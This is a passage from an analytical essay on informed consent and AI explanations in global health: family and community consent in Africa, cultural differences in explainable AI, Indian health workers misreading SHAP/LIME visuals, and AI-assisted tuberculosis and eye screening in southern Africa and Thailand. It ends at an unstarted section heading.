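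In parts of rural Africa, researchers begin with community or household leaders rather than the patient. *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* reports that people in north-west Cameroon said the *fon*, the traditional ruler, should be the first to consent to a medical study. *Gurus and Griots* describes a custom among three ethnic groups in north-eastern Ghana, where the household head may not speak to researchers directly when they first visit. The researchers explain the study to a younger relative, who passes it on. The head then sleeps on the matter, consults the ancestors and the adults of the household, and meets the team later. Researchers who want to recruit a married woman also need her husband's permission.

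For *Gendered negotiations for research participation in community-based studies* (2017), Kamuya, Molyneux and Theobald observed fieldworkers in two studies on the Kenyan coast in 2010 and 2011. One study was of a respiratory virus in 47 households, and the other was a malaria vaccine trial with 900 children. The consent process began with the male household head. One male fieldworker explained that a wife "can't decide anything because she is a visitor" in her husband's home. A woman who disobeyed her husband risked being "chased away".

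Decisions within households were less one-sided. Women consulted grandmothers, brothers and grown-up children, and some influenced the decision without appearing to. Those whose wishes had been ignored sometimes made what Kamuya and colleagues call "silent refusals", avoiding follow-up visits and giving plausible excuses. Deferring to a husband could also protect a mother, because the community would blame her more harshly than him if a child suffered side effects.

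*Voluntary participation and comprehension of informed consent in a genetic epidemiological study* (Marshall, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2014) found much less deference in Ibadan, a large Nigerian city. It surveyed 215 women who had joined research on breast cancer. Of the 165 who were married, 31 (19%) had asked their husband's permission, and women with less schooling were more likely to have done so. Nobody had asked a community elder. The survey may understate deference, because more than half of the women had finished high school and it missed any women whose husbands had refused. Even so, a framework that required the husband's signature throughout Nigeria would have made permission compulsory for the four in five wives who had not asked for it.

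### How much do people understand?

Critics of individual consent often add that patients in poor countries can't understand the forms. Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies, published up to 2013, of what clinical trial participants or their parents understood. Most of the studies took place in middle- and high-income countries.

| What participants understood | Share, all countries | Low-income countries compared with the rest |
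|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | Lower |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | Lower |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | No significant difference |
| Their information would stay confidential | 66.2% | No significant difference |
| Enough to name at least one risk | 54.9% | No significant difference |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% | Lower |

Poor understanding is common everywhere, and it did not improve over thirty years. *What does it take to conduct clinical trials in African countries?* cites a survey of cancer patients at a leading American institute, where 70% did not understand that their experimental treatment was unproven. *Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?* reports that in a trial in Burkina Faso, only 41 of 162 respondents remembered that the children were getting different medicines.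 Many thought of the trial mainly as aid for the poor.

Low-income countries did significantly worse on three of the 11 parts of informed consent that Tam and colleagues could compare, and two of those concern the freedom to refuse. They suspect that some patients are afraid to refuse because their doctor might disapprove. If so, asking the husband to leave the room would not make the decision free, and a relative willing to argue with the doctor might help.

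Patients may misunderstand a disclosure because their language has no exact word for a key term. *Post-consent assessment of dental subjects' understanding of informed consent* reports that Yoruba, widely spoken in southern Nigeria, has no exact word for "research". The closest terms mean "investigation" or "examination", so a patient who agrees to research on her scan may think she has agreed to a check-up. "Training a model" is unlikely to be easier to translate.

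Nearly all of these figures concern consent in trials rather than in ordinary care. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa, notes that very few researchers have examined consent in ordinary care, especially in Africa, although far more people see a doctor than join a trial. Some fairly simple measures seem to help. Tam and colleagues cite an analysis in which better forms and longer conversations improved understanding, while multimedia presentations did not.

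### Five ways to ask

Hospitals and researchers already use several alternatives to a single signed form. They differ mainly in who authorises what, and when.

*Community permission followed by individual consent* is common in African field research. A study of Hausa women in northern Nigeria, *Parity, dental caries and implications for maternal depletion syndrome*, followed these steps:

1. The researchers asked the village leaders for permission to work there.
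2. A local man who spoke Hausa helped them to contact the husbands, and they obtained the husbands' consent.
3. They read the translated form aloud to women who could not read.
4. Each woman who was willing signed it or gave a thumbprint, and the researchers included nobody else.

The woman makes the final decision, but by then several people with power over her have already agreed. A scientist in the Cameroonian study said that when community leaders ask people to take part, "they tend to accept". They may accept because they trust the leaders or because they fear them, and a signed consent form can't show which.

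In *family-mediated disclosure*, a South Asian practice that Kiran Raj Pandey described, the doctor tells the relatives first, they decide what to pass on to the patient, and treatment goes ahead with their agreement. Under Fan's rules, the doctor monitors the family and tells the patient if they appear to be acting against her interests. Under Blackhall and colleagues' advice, the doctor would first ask the patient whether she wants her relatives to take this role.

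With *broad consent*, a hospital asks once for permission to use records or samples in a class of future projects, such as any research on lung disease. When it asks, it states the limits, for instance that it will not pass anything to insurers. A committee then checks each new project against those limits. Patients can withdraw, but usually only from future uses. In effect, they authorise the committee to decide for them, so how well the arrangement works depends on the committee's members.

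With *dynamic consent*, a patient records her choices on a website or an app, receives a message when someone proposes a new use of her data, and can change her mind at any time. This suits a patient who has her own phone and time to read. On a shared phone like those in Lahore, each message would reveal to the household what she had agreed to.

Under an *opt-out*, the hospital or government announces a use, includes everyone's records, and removes those of people who object. England has had a national opt-out since 2018 for the use of confidential patient information in research and planning. An opt-out is fair only if people have heard the announcement and feel able to refuse. Tam and colleagues found that understanding of the right to refuse was weaker in low-income countries.

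### What AI adds

All five methods presuppose that somebody can say what the patient is agreeing to. AI makes that harder in four ways.

Patients never see some AI tools that affect their care. Suppose software moves the five most worrying scans in a radiologist's queue to the front. If a patient who refused AI was tenth and all five came from behind her, she is now fifteenth. The hospital can keep the software away from her scan, but she still waits longer because it is used on everyone else's. Individual consent is the wrong safeguard for tools of this kind. The decision has to be made for the whole hospital, with public notice and some way for patients to object.

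Developers also want to build AI systems from existing health data. *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health* (Shaw, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on the WHO-organised Global Forum on Bioethics in Research, where 87 people from 31 countries met in Cape Town in November 2022 to discuss AI. Participants widely recognised that explicit individual consent may not suit such systems. Some suggested that communities oversee the uses of the data instead, but the meeting left open how this would work. A case study of five African countries found that some of them still require individual consent before health data go abroad, so a community board could not replace it for those transfers.

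Another project presented in Cape Town planned to record people's tribe, clan or religion so that its developers could check the algorithm for bias against any group. Some members of a group might want to be counted and others not. Asking each person for consent can also skew the data, because those who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 records come from poorer patients. If 70% of the better-off patients and 50% of the poorer ones agree, the developer gets 56,000 records from better-off patients and 10,000 from poorer ones. Poorer patients' share falls from 20% to about 15%, and the model has less data about them to learn from.

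Patients may still want to be asked. In *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025) analysed answers from 6,904 Canadians. With informed consent, 64.7% were comfortable with scientists using their health data for AI research, but only 47.4% were comfortable without explicit consent, even if the data were de-identified. In Canada at least, many people do not regard de-identification as a substitute for consent. Lower-income respondents were less comfortable in both cases, so the uneven agreement in the example is plausible.

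Models can change after a patient has consented to their use. She might agree to software that looks for tuberculosis, and a later update might also estimate her risk of heart disease. A clinic can't seek fresh consent for every correction, but a new purpose, a new kind of data or a larger role in the decision would each justify asking again. Withdrawing consent is harder, because the hospital can delete her image, but a model already trained on it will still reflect it unless the developer retrains the model without it.

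Finally, staff may be unable to explain the tool because nobody has explained it to them. In Baka and colleagues' interviews with people who build health AI in poorer countries, some participants said that local developers, regulators and researchers often lacked formal training in AI ethics and relied on foreign experts. Permission from a chief or husband doesn't solve this problem, because he wouldn't understand what he was agreeing to either.

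### Can a person still say no?

The main objection to involving families and leaders is that they may silence the people with least power. In Kenya, Kamuya and colleagues first held discussions with whole households, and the women said little. For the malaria trial, the researchers held separate groups for men and women. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a similar case, in which the male relatives of a young Latino immigrant woman with terminal cancer dominated the decisions and limited direct conversation with her. A chief may also speak for the village's largest clan but not for a small one.

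One of the Nigerian women Marshall and colleagues interviewed, a participant without cancer, said that when an elder consents for you, "you are under compulsion to do it".

A clinic can meet much of this objection if it treats permission from a leader or husband only as permission to ask the patient. A worker, of the same sex if possible, then speaks to the patient alone, and her refusal is final. Refusing also has to be safe, so the clinic could tell the family only that she "was not selected", and it should avoid sending her choice to a household phone. Rui Deng, another contributor to Fan's volume, proposes a similar rule for medical research in mainland China, under which the family may veto a relative's participation but never compel it.

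The models give different results when the patient and the family disagree.

| Situation | Individual consent | Deng's rule for research | Fan's shared authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient refuses, the family agrees | No | No | The doctor may side with the family, but must persuade her unless the case is urgent |
| The patient agrees, the family refuses | Yes | No | The doctor backs the side that better protects her medical interests |
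| The family agrees, the patient has not been told | Not valid | Not valid | Acceptable while the family acts in her interests |

A private veto lets a woman refuse what others have accepted for her, but it doesn't help when they refuse something she wants. In a vaccine trial, a husband's refusal usually does his wife little harm. If he refuses an AI reading of her X-ray at the only clinic in the district, she may go without a diagnosis. Deng's rule therefore shouldn't be extended from research to care. In care, the patient's own consent has to be enough, and the clinic may need a way to act on it discreetly.

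The veto also has to work for stored data. A Kenyan mother could keep her child out of a study by being away when the fieldworker called, but she can't refuse that way when a developer copies a database. An opt-out would require her to find an office and object openly, perhaps with her husband's help. The nearest equivalent of her silent refusal is for the clinic to keep a record out of training until the patient has agreed in private. As in the example of the 100,000 records, the developer would then have less data, and probably too little from poorer patients.

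## Do people in different cultures need different explanations of AI?

Consent means little if patients don't know what the software does, so the frameworks ask clinics to explain it. Most COMFORT patients in both the Global North and the Global South wanted AI they could understand, but they answered without seeing an explanation. An explanation that satisfies a patient in Berlin could confuse a patient in a north Indian village, either because of her culture or because she has had less schooling.

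### Four common kinds of explanation

Many medical AI programs reach a result through so many small calculations that not even their developers can follow them. Developers therefore often use a second program to explain the result afterwards. Researchers call work on such explanations explainable AI, or XAI.

Suppose an app reports that a woman with a cough probably has tuberculosis. The health worker might see one of these explanations.

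| Method | What appears on the screen | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Cough: +30 points. Night sweats: +20 points." | How percentages work, and that the points describe the program's estimate, not how serious each symptom is |
| Heat map | Her chest X-ray with part of the left lung in red | What a healthy lung looks like, and that red means "this affected the result", not "this is diseased" |
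| Similar cases | Three earlier patients with similar X-rays, two of whom had tuberculosis | That these are other people, and that the program has its own measure of similarity |
| Counterfactual | "Without the night sweats, the result would have been 'unlikely'." | How to reason about something that did not happen, and that stopping the sweats would not cure her |

The points in the first row follow the logic of SHAP, one of the two most popular methods. SHAP adds the pieces of information in every possible order, records how much each one changes the estimate, and averages the changes. Suppose the app gives an average patient a 10% chance of tuberculosis. Knowing only about the cough would raise this to 30%, knowing only about the night sweats to 20%, and knowing about both to 60%.

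- The cough adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 30.
- The night sweats add 10 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, an average of 20.

With the starting 10%, the contributions add up to 60%. This explains the program's arithmetic exactly, but doesn't show whether the arithmetic makes medical sense.

The other popular method, LIME, alters parts of the input, such as patches of a photograph, and records how the result changes. It then highlights the patches that counted for or against the result.

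All four kinds of explanation are most useful to readers who can compare them with their own medical knowledge. A radiologist who sees a heat map centred on the patient's collarbone will suspect an error, but someone who has never learned to read an X-ray won't know that anything is wrong. The kind of explanation matters too. In the loan-decision experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants' understanding differed significantly between feature-based and counterfactual explanations.

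### Inner states and social roles

The philosophers Uwe Peters and Mary Carman make the main argument that culture also matters. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), they say that most XAI tools explain a result by what goes on inside the program, often using words for mental states, such as "thinks", "knows" or "is confident". Designers defend this style by saying that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires.

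Psychologists have found that participants from individualist cultures such as the United States, where people tend to see the self as separate from others, mostly explained behaviour by a person's character, attitudes or beliefs. Participants from more collectivist cultures, such as India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China, more often cited social norms, roles or circumstances. Asked why a nurse is helping a patient, someone in the first group might say that she is kind, while someone in the second might say that it is her job. Peters and Carman infer that many people in collectivist cultures may find the usual AI explanations unsatisfying and trust them less.

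They illustrate the alternative with Wiski, a program that recommends exercises to students. Its original explanation reads "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" For readers who look to external factors, they rewrite it as "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

Peters and Carman searched three databases in July 2022 to find out whether researchers had considered such differences. They kept 206 studies published from 2012 onwards that asked people about AI explanations.

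| Finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Showed no awareness that culture might affect the results | 193 of 206 (93.7%) |
| Tested explanations based on the inside of the model | 183 of 206 |
| Considered external factors such as social rules or functions | 7 of 206 |
| Compared people's responses to the two styles | 0 of 206 |
| Did not report participants' country or region | 99 of 206 |
| Sampled only WEIRD populations | 87 of the 107 that did report it |
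| Drew conclusions about people beyond those studied | 75 of the 107 that did report it |

Of the 75 studies with broad conclusions, 63 had sampled only WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews of such studies, and 28 did not mention that culture might affect what people need from an explanation.

The review is strong evidence that researchers seldom checked whether their findings hold in other cultures, because two people classified every paper independently and mostly agreed. But the search covered only papers in English, and Peters and Carman note that Chinese research might change the results. They also used a participant's country as a stand-in for culture, which groups a software engineer in Bangalore with a farm labourer in Bihar.

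The review doesn't show that Indian and American users respond differently to AI explanations, and Peters and Carman acknowledge that the data to settle this were missing. Their argument also relies on psychological studies that were mostly about human behaviour, and people may not explain software in the same way. One study they cite found that WEIRD participants emphasised how human-like a virtual agent was, while other participants emphasised that it was artificial. People who regard a program as a machine may not expect it to have a character or a social role.

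Medical explanations also often refer to the patient rather than to anything like a belief. When an app highlights a baby's yellow feet, Peters and Carman would class the explanation as internal because it describes what determined the program's result, but a parent would probably see it as a fact about the baby. In the Wiski example, the second version both removes "thinks" and adds evidence from other users, so if students in Delhi preferred it, researchers could not tell whether they liked the social reference or the extra information.

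No one seems to have tested the argument directly on patients or health workers yet, and newer research on what people want from AI is still narrow. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) uses data from English-speaking online workers in a set of countries that includes one in Africa and two in South America. Peters and Carman recommend that researchers ask each participant about nationality, home language, ethnicity and relevant values, and then test which of these best predicts the response. Researchers would then not have to assume that everyone in a country such as India is collectivist.

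They would also have to measure how well people perform with each explanation, not just which one they prefer. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 young adults tried three kinds of explanation. They liked explanations in words best, but made the fewest consecutive mistakes with decision trees, which are diagrams of yes-or-no steps. Those who favoured a feature-importance map did not do best with one. Even if Koreans and Americans preferred different explanations, each group might make better decisions with a kind it liked less.

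### Health workers in rural India

The most detailed field evidence comes from Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states. In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) studied how community health workers there imagined AI. Between June and August 2020, the team sent 21 workers a short Hindi video in which a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone app, which diagnoses pneumonia. Eight saw a version with an enthusiastic mother, and 13 saw one with a suspicious mother. The team then interviewed the workers by telephone.

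The workers knew very little about AI and often assumed it worked like human intelligence. Although the video's script included a warning that the app sometimes made mistakes, they trusted it and often believed it had more expertise than they did. They also thought they would notice an error, and would usually deal with it by rerunning the app until it gave the diagnosis they believed was right.

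That habit would undermine the accuracy the developer had measured. Suppose the app wrongly finds pneumonia in 10% of healthy children and its errors are independent across scans. If a worker wrongly believes a healthy child has pneumonia and scans up to three times, she will get a false positive in 27% of cases (1 − 0.9³). In practice the app would tend to repeat its mistakes on the same child, so the figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

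In a later study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), 35 women from the same state tried a mock-up of an app that diagnoses jaundice in newborns. They had been community health workers for 14 years on average, and 28 of them had at most a high-school education. Each woman photographed a doll that the team had coloured yellow. The tablet then displayed a result that the team had chosen in advance, followed by explanations in the form of simplified LIME and SHAP pictures of a baby with some body parts highlighted.

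All of the workers struggled with the explanations. Most thought the highlighted parts were the ones with jaundice, but the highlights were meant to mark the parts that had contributed most to the result. The workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but after seeing the picture they began to talk about "less jaundice in the foot". Only one of the 35 could use the colour scale. When an explanation contradicted what they knew, they tended to doubt their own knowledge, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong".

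Staff at a local partner organisation warned that red would suggest danger, so the team replaced it before the interviews. When yellow and green also misled people, the team tried pink, and finally removed colour and labelled the body parts in words. With some help, a few workers then understood the pictures roughly as intended, but most still thought the circles marked symptoms.

Despite this, the workers strongly wanted explanations in the app. They had only a few weeks of medical training and hoped to learn from the explanations. They also expected explanations to convince parents that the app's result was not random and that the baby needed a doctor. One worried that too much detail would make villagers panic. Another wanted the team to remove both pictures unless workers could understand them.

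People may learn less from AI explanations than hoped. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites an earlier experiment in which AI advice with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned. As its title suggests, explanations that address a likely misunderstanding may do better. For a health worker, that might mean an explanation of why the baby's yellow skin is not just its natural colour.

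Because the team chose every result, the jaundice study could not measure how often a worker would accept a wrong one, only how she talked about the app. It also had no comparison group, such as nurses in Delhi or health workers in Kentucky, so it can't show that the difficulties were specific to India.

Some explanations may work better if users can experiment with them. In *Explorable Explainable AI* (2024), Ian René Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues gave community health workers in rural India a mock-up that predicted child malnutrition and let them explore the explanation interactively. In interviews, the workers showed a more nuanced understanding of AI and were better able to contest its decisions. They also linked their understanding to their social and political circumstances, which redesigning the interface would not change.

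### Culture, schooling, training and role

The misreadings in the jaundice study are specific enough to suggest their causes. The causes in the last column are inferences, because the study did not test for them.

| What the workers saw | How some of them read it | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on the body parts that contributed most | Those parts had jaundice | Training, in which pictures of the body show symptoms |
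| Three pictures of the baby, one for each possible severity | One baby falling ill, recovering and relapsing | Little experience of a program that ranks alternatives |
| "95% confidence" | A body temperature of 95 degrees | Daily use of Fahrenheit thermometers |
| The number −0.000010 | 10 | Schooling in mathematics |
| A Hindi word for "predicted" that also means "prophecy" | An uncertain result that a doctor would confirm | Language |

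Most of these would be unsurprising in a Western country. American nurses also use Fahrenheit, and red means danger on road signs in most of the world. Specialists misread the same kinds of pictures. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often trusted explanation tools such as SHAP too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. If people with advanced degrees in the subject struggle, the health workers' difficulties are weak evidence of a cultural difference.

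Language has the clearest effect of any cultural factor, though here it may have helped. The worker who took the Hindi word to mean an uncertain result understood the app better than her colleagues who thought it could not be wrong. Okolo, who led both Indian studies and co-wrote the IAC framework, describes other barriers in her work on intercultural explanation, including technical jargon and explanations that are harder to understand than the result itself. These barriers affect people everywhere, but more often where people have less schooling and few technical terms have been translated.

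A person's role also affects what they need from an explanation. The health workers compared the app with thermometers and blood pressure monitors, which they used every day without knowing how they worked. Doctors normally interpreted detailed test reports, so the workers were uncomfortable with the idea that they should know exactly how the app reached its result. They cared more about what it did and how to describe its output to families. *Studying AI Explanations to Improve Healthcare for Underserved Communities*, from Partnership on AI, likewise describes an explanation system for technicians who record the heart's electrical activity. Healthcare fieldwork for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found that staffing and shifts also affected what people needed explained.

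People with similar backgrounds can still want very different things from an explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) reports comments from a study of roughly 700 people who saw explanations of health-related results. Some disliked comparisons with other people because everyone's circumstances are different. Others wanted more statistics, and a few wanted to hear the news from a human. Giving every Indian user an explanation based on social roles would ignore this variation.

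Researchers could separate these causes by showing the same explanation to doctors and community health workers in both India and Germany, in their own languages. If Indian and German doctors understood it similarly but health workers in both countries struggled, training would be the main cause. If Indian doctors and health workers both preferred explanations based on role while their German counterparts did not, that would strongly support Peters and Carman. Researchers would also have to match the participants' schooling, because a German health worker has usually spent longer in school than an Indian one.

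### Explanations from chatbots

Chatbots could remove some of these barriers. A health worker who does not understand a chart can ask for another explanation in ordinary words, and many models can answer in her own language. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025) studied a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs, community health workers in India, backed by human experts when it could not answer. The workers used it privately for basic or sensitive questions that they hesitated to ask their supervisors. They also trusted its answers and treated it as an authority.

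An easy explanation can make that trust riskier. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI role-play as communication training for ASHAs, describes an experiment in which other researchers showed ASHAs chatbot messages in different styles. The ASHAs preferred messages written as stories, but these led them to rely on the chatbot uncritically. A designer who considered only cultural fit would therefore choose the style that made workers least careful.

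The same danger exists in the West. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations made more than 1,500 people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even when those decisions were wrong. Chatbots add another problem because they generate their explanations as text, which may not match how they reached the answer. A fluent explanation in Hindi could be easier to follow than a SHAP chart but less accurate about how the program works.

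Vota (2026) argues in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* that many health workers are sceptical of AI for good reasons, and that the digital health sector wrongly treats their scepticism as a lack of training. This is an opinion piece, but it is compatible with the Indian findings. Most of the women interviewed in Uttar Pradesh had not previously heard of AI, and some could become more sceptical after a few wrong diagnoses.

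### Is proof of accuracy enough?

One health worker in the jaundice study compared the app with other devices and asked, "How can I tell how these machines work? They just do." The American ethicist Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often relied on plausible explanations that turned out to be false. London concluded that a medical AI needs evidence that it is accurate and reliable for a particular task, and that insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a better tool.

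In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current methods of explaining AI cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient, though they may help developers find faults. For example, a heat map can show which part of an X-ray affected the result but not what the program detected there, so doctors assume it detected what they would have looked for. To keep patients safe, the three researchers recommended rigorous validation, which means testing the program on patients it has not seen before, including patients from other hospitals.

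The best reply is that a program can pass such tests for a bad reason. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because the hospitals that supplied the data sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. The researchers noticed the rule because that model was simple enough to read. This is a strong case for models that experts can inspect, but a weaker one for showing every patient a chart.

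A second reply concerns responsibility. In 2022 Chang Ho Yoon and colleagues argued that the methods for evaluating drugs don't cover all the legal and ethical questions that arise when a program in effect makes the decision. A drug doesn't decide who should receive it, but a program can refuse a patient a referral. She may need the reason in order to challenge the refusal, even if the program is right 95% of the time.

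Evidence that an AI tool works matters more where no doctor can check its output. In a hospital, one of the main arguments for an explanation is that a specialist can use it to catch mistakes. In Uttar Pradesh, workers who saw something odd in an explanation doubted themselves. If that is typical, explaining each result protects village patients less than hospital patients, and might even harm them by making a wrong result more convincing.

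But that evidence has to come from similar patients. A thermometer works much the same way on everyone, whereas an app that looks for yellow skin may do worse on darker skin, as skin-disease tools already do. Even if an app has the same error rates everywhere, its results can mean different things in different places. Suppose a tuberculosis app catches 90% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

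| | Hospital chest clinic | Village screening |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with tuberculosis | 200 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged person has tuberculosis | 69% | 8% |

The app might produce a persuasive heat map for every villager it wrongly flags. A more useful explanation would be that about one in 12 people the app flags here has tuberculosis, so everyone it flags needs a second test. A health worker can understand this and repeat it to a family without knowing how the program works. It resembles the explanations by role and context that Peters and Carman recommend for collectivist cultures, but the reason to prefer it here is that people learn from it what to do next, which would help American patients too.

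Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected more than 5,000 clinical questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared the answers of several AI systems with those of local clinicians (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*). This comparison gives a health ministry better grounds for a decision than test results from Boston would, but it doesn't show whether workers act on the answers correctly or whether patients recover.

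Validation also depends on someone with the power to demand it. *Grounding Explainability Within the Context of Global South in XAI* (Singh, Slupczynski and colleagues, 2022), a position paper without data of its own, argues that in rural India the institutions that could hold developers to account are weak or missing. Singh and colleagues want explanations that people who cannot read could use to demand accountability. Their concern shows a limit of London's argument, because a villager can't inspect a validation study and has to trust that a regulator did. If no regulator has checked, she at least needs to know who chose the app, whether anyone has tested it on people like her, and where to complain if it is wrong. The four common kinds of explanation don't include this information.

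## Can the urgent need for care justify less information and weaker consent?

A health worker who warns villagers that most people the app flags don't have tuberculosis is giving them useful information, but other people are waiting to see her. Okolo and González Amador suspected that scarcity might outrank the duty to inform but didn't develop the argument. Its steps are easy to set out:

1. Many places have far more patients than their health workers can see.
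2. Informing a patient and asking for consent takes time that the worker could spend on the next one.
3. People who wait longer, or whom nobody sees, may become sicker or die.
4. These patients need care more than they need information about software.
5. Therefore, where care is scarce, health workers may tell patients less and settle for weaker consent.

How much force this has depends on how much time informing takes, whose time it is, and how much good the tool does.

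### A day in the screening queue

The numbers in this example are invented. A health worker has 400 minutes a day to screen people for tuberculosis with an AI app. Each screening takes 10 minutes, so she sees 40 people. If 2% of them have the disease and the app detects 90% of those, she finds 40 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.72 cases a day. The IAC briefing and its twelve questions would add 10 minutes per person.

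| Arrangement | Minutes per person | People seen | Cases found per day | Cases found in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 10 | 40 | 0.72 | 180 |
| The health worker does all of IAC herself | 20 | 20 | 0.36 | 90 |
| Others brief people in the queue, and the health worker spends one minute on individual consent | 11 | 36 | 0.65 | 162 |

If the health worker did everything herself, including explaining the app, she would miss 90 people with tuberculosis a year. That is a serious harm, and supporters of informed consent should admit it. But if a colleague explained the app to the queue, she would miss only 18. Most of the conflict between care and consent in this example therefore comes from how patients are told about the app.

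The example also assumes that someone is always waiting. On a day when 15 people come, the health worker can take each of them through the full procedure and still finish early.

Another assumption is that explanations don't improve anyone's health. A flagged patient still has to give a sputum sample, come back for the result and take medicine for months. Suppose 80% of flagged patients do all this without an explanation. Then 0.576 people a day (0.72 × 0.8) reach treatment. If the short briefing raised the share to 90%, about 0.58 people a day (0.65 × 0.9) would reach treatment, so the briefing wouldn't reduce the number treated. With the full procedure, only 0.36 people a day would reach treatment even if every flagged patient followed through.

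The 90% sensitivity is realistic. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* puts the sensitivity of software that reads chest X-rays at 86% to 91%. The software also raises many false alarms. In *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays*, Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues (2024) tested one such program on adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa. When set to catch 90% of cases, it correctly ruled out tuberculosis in only 68.2% of those without the disease, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*. At that rate, the health worker would wrongly flag about 12 of her 40 patients every day.

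### Chest X-rays in southern Africa

Tuberculosis screening is the best real example supporting the scarcity argument, because without software nobody may read the X-ray in time to act on it. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021) describes mobile camps that offered free health checks in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. The team could not employ a radiologist to read X-rays on the spot, so a program called CAD4TB scored each image from 0 to 100. Anyone with symptoms or a score above a set threshold gave sputum for a laboratory test. Of the 9,914 people X-rayed, 99 had confirmed tuberculosis. Nearly four in five of these had no symptoms, so without the software the camps would have sent them home.

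The software needed supervision, however. For the first 1,090 people, the team used a threshold of 60, based on earlier studies. A radiologist who later read the images judged 198 of them abnormal, and the software had flagged only 54 of those. The team lowered the threshold to 25 and made home visits to collect sputum from people the software had wrongly cleared. The scarcity argument is strongest for clinics that have no specialist, but those clinics would not have noticed the problem.

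A larger trial, TB TRIAGE+, screened 20,023 adults in 182 villages in Lesotho and three South African neighbourhoods between 2022 and 2024. IDSA Reporter's *Adding CRP to CAD-guided TB screening offers no benefit* (2026) reports that X-ray software followed by a sputum test found 69 of 73 cases. Adding a blood test to decide who needed the sputum test lowered the number found to 60. Screening with the software cost $20 per person. About 0.5% of participants had confirmed tuberculosis, a quarter of the share in the invented example. At that rate, the health worker who gave no briefing would find 0.18 cases a day, and taking one minute for consent would mean missing four or five cases a year instead of 18.

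The trial also shows that consent is possible in such places. According to *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, participants gave written consent before any procedure, or witnessed spoken consent if they could not read. They could refuse to take part, but the alternative was often poor care. Low (2026) reports in *Test more people to reduce new TB deaths, study finds* that many people who go to South Africa's public clinics with tuberculosis symptoms aren't tested.

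Researchers have to ask for consent because ethics committees require it, and their grants pay for the staff who ask. Routine screening usually has no such committee or grant. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) cites a South African programme with AI-assisted X-rays that had reached more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by late 2024. Researchers have documented what people learn about the software in such programmes much less than what the trial participants learned, although it matters far more.

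### Eye screening in Thailand

An older case shows that informing patients is only one of many things that can slow a clinic down. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of the company's eye-screening system in 11 Thai clinics. The system looked for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Nurses had previously sent photographs of patients' eyes to specialists elsewhere, who could take weeks to reply, while the software could return a result within minutes.

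The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses put through it in the first six months, often because the room was too bright or the photograph was blurred. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist, sometimes at a distant hospital. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100, the same proportion that the invented health worker lost to the IAC procedure.

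The clinics were running the system as part of a study, so nurses explained it to patients and asked them to join. Those who declined kept the existing service. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% declined because they thought they would have to go to the hospital. She said patients cared less about the system's accuracy than about whether it would waste their time. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining, to spare them the journey.

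The patients therefore wanted to know what would happen to them if the system flagged or rejected their photograph. AI briefings don't usually cover this, though it takes only a few sentences to explain. The system was accurate. In a 2022 study of 7,651 Thai patients, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that it caught 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease, while the retina specialists who read the images caught 84.8%.

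### A language model in Nairobi clinics

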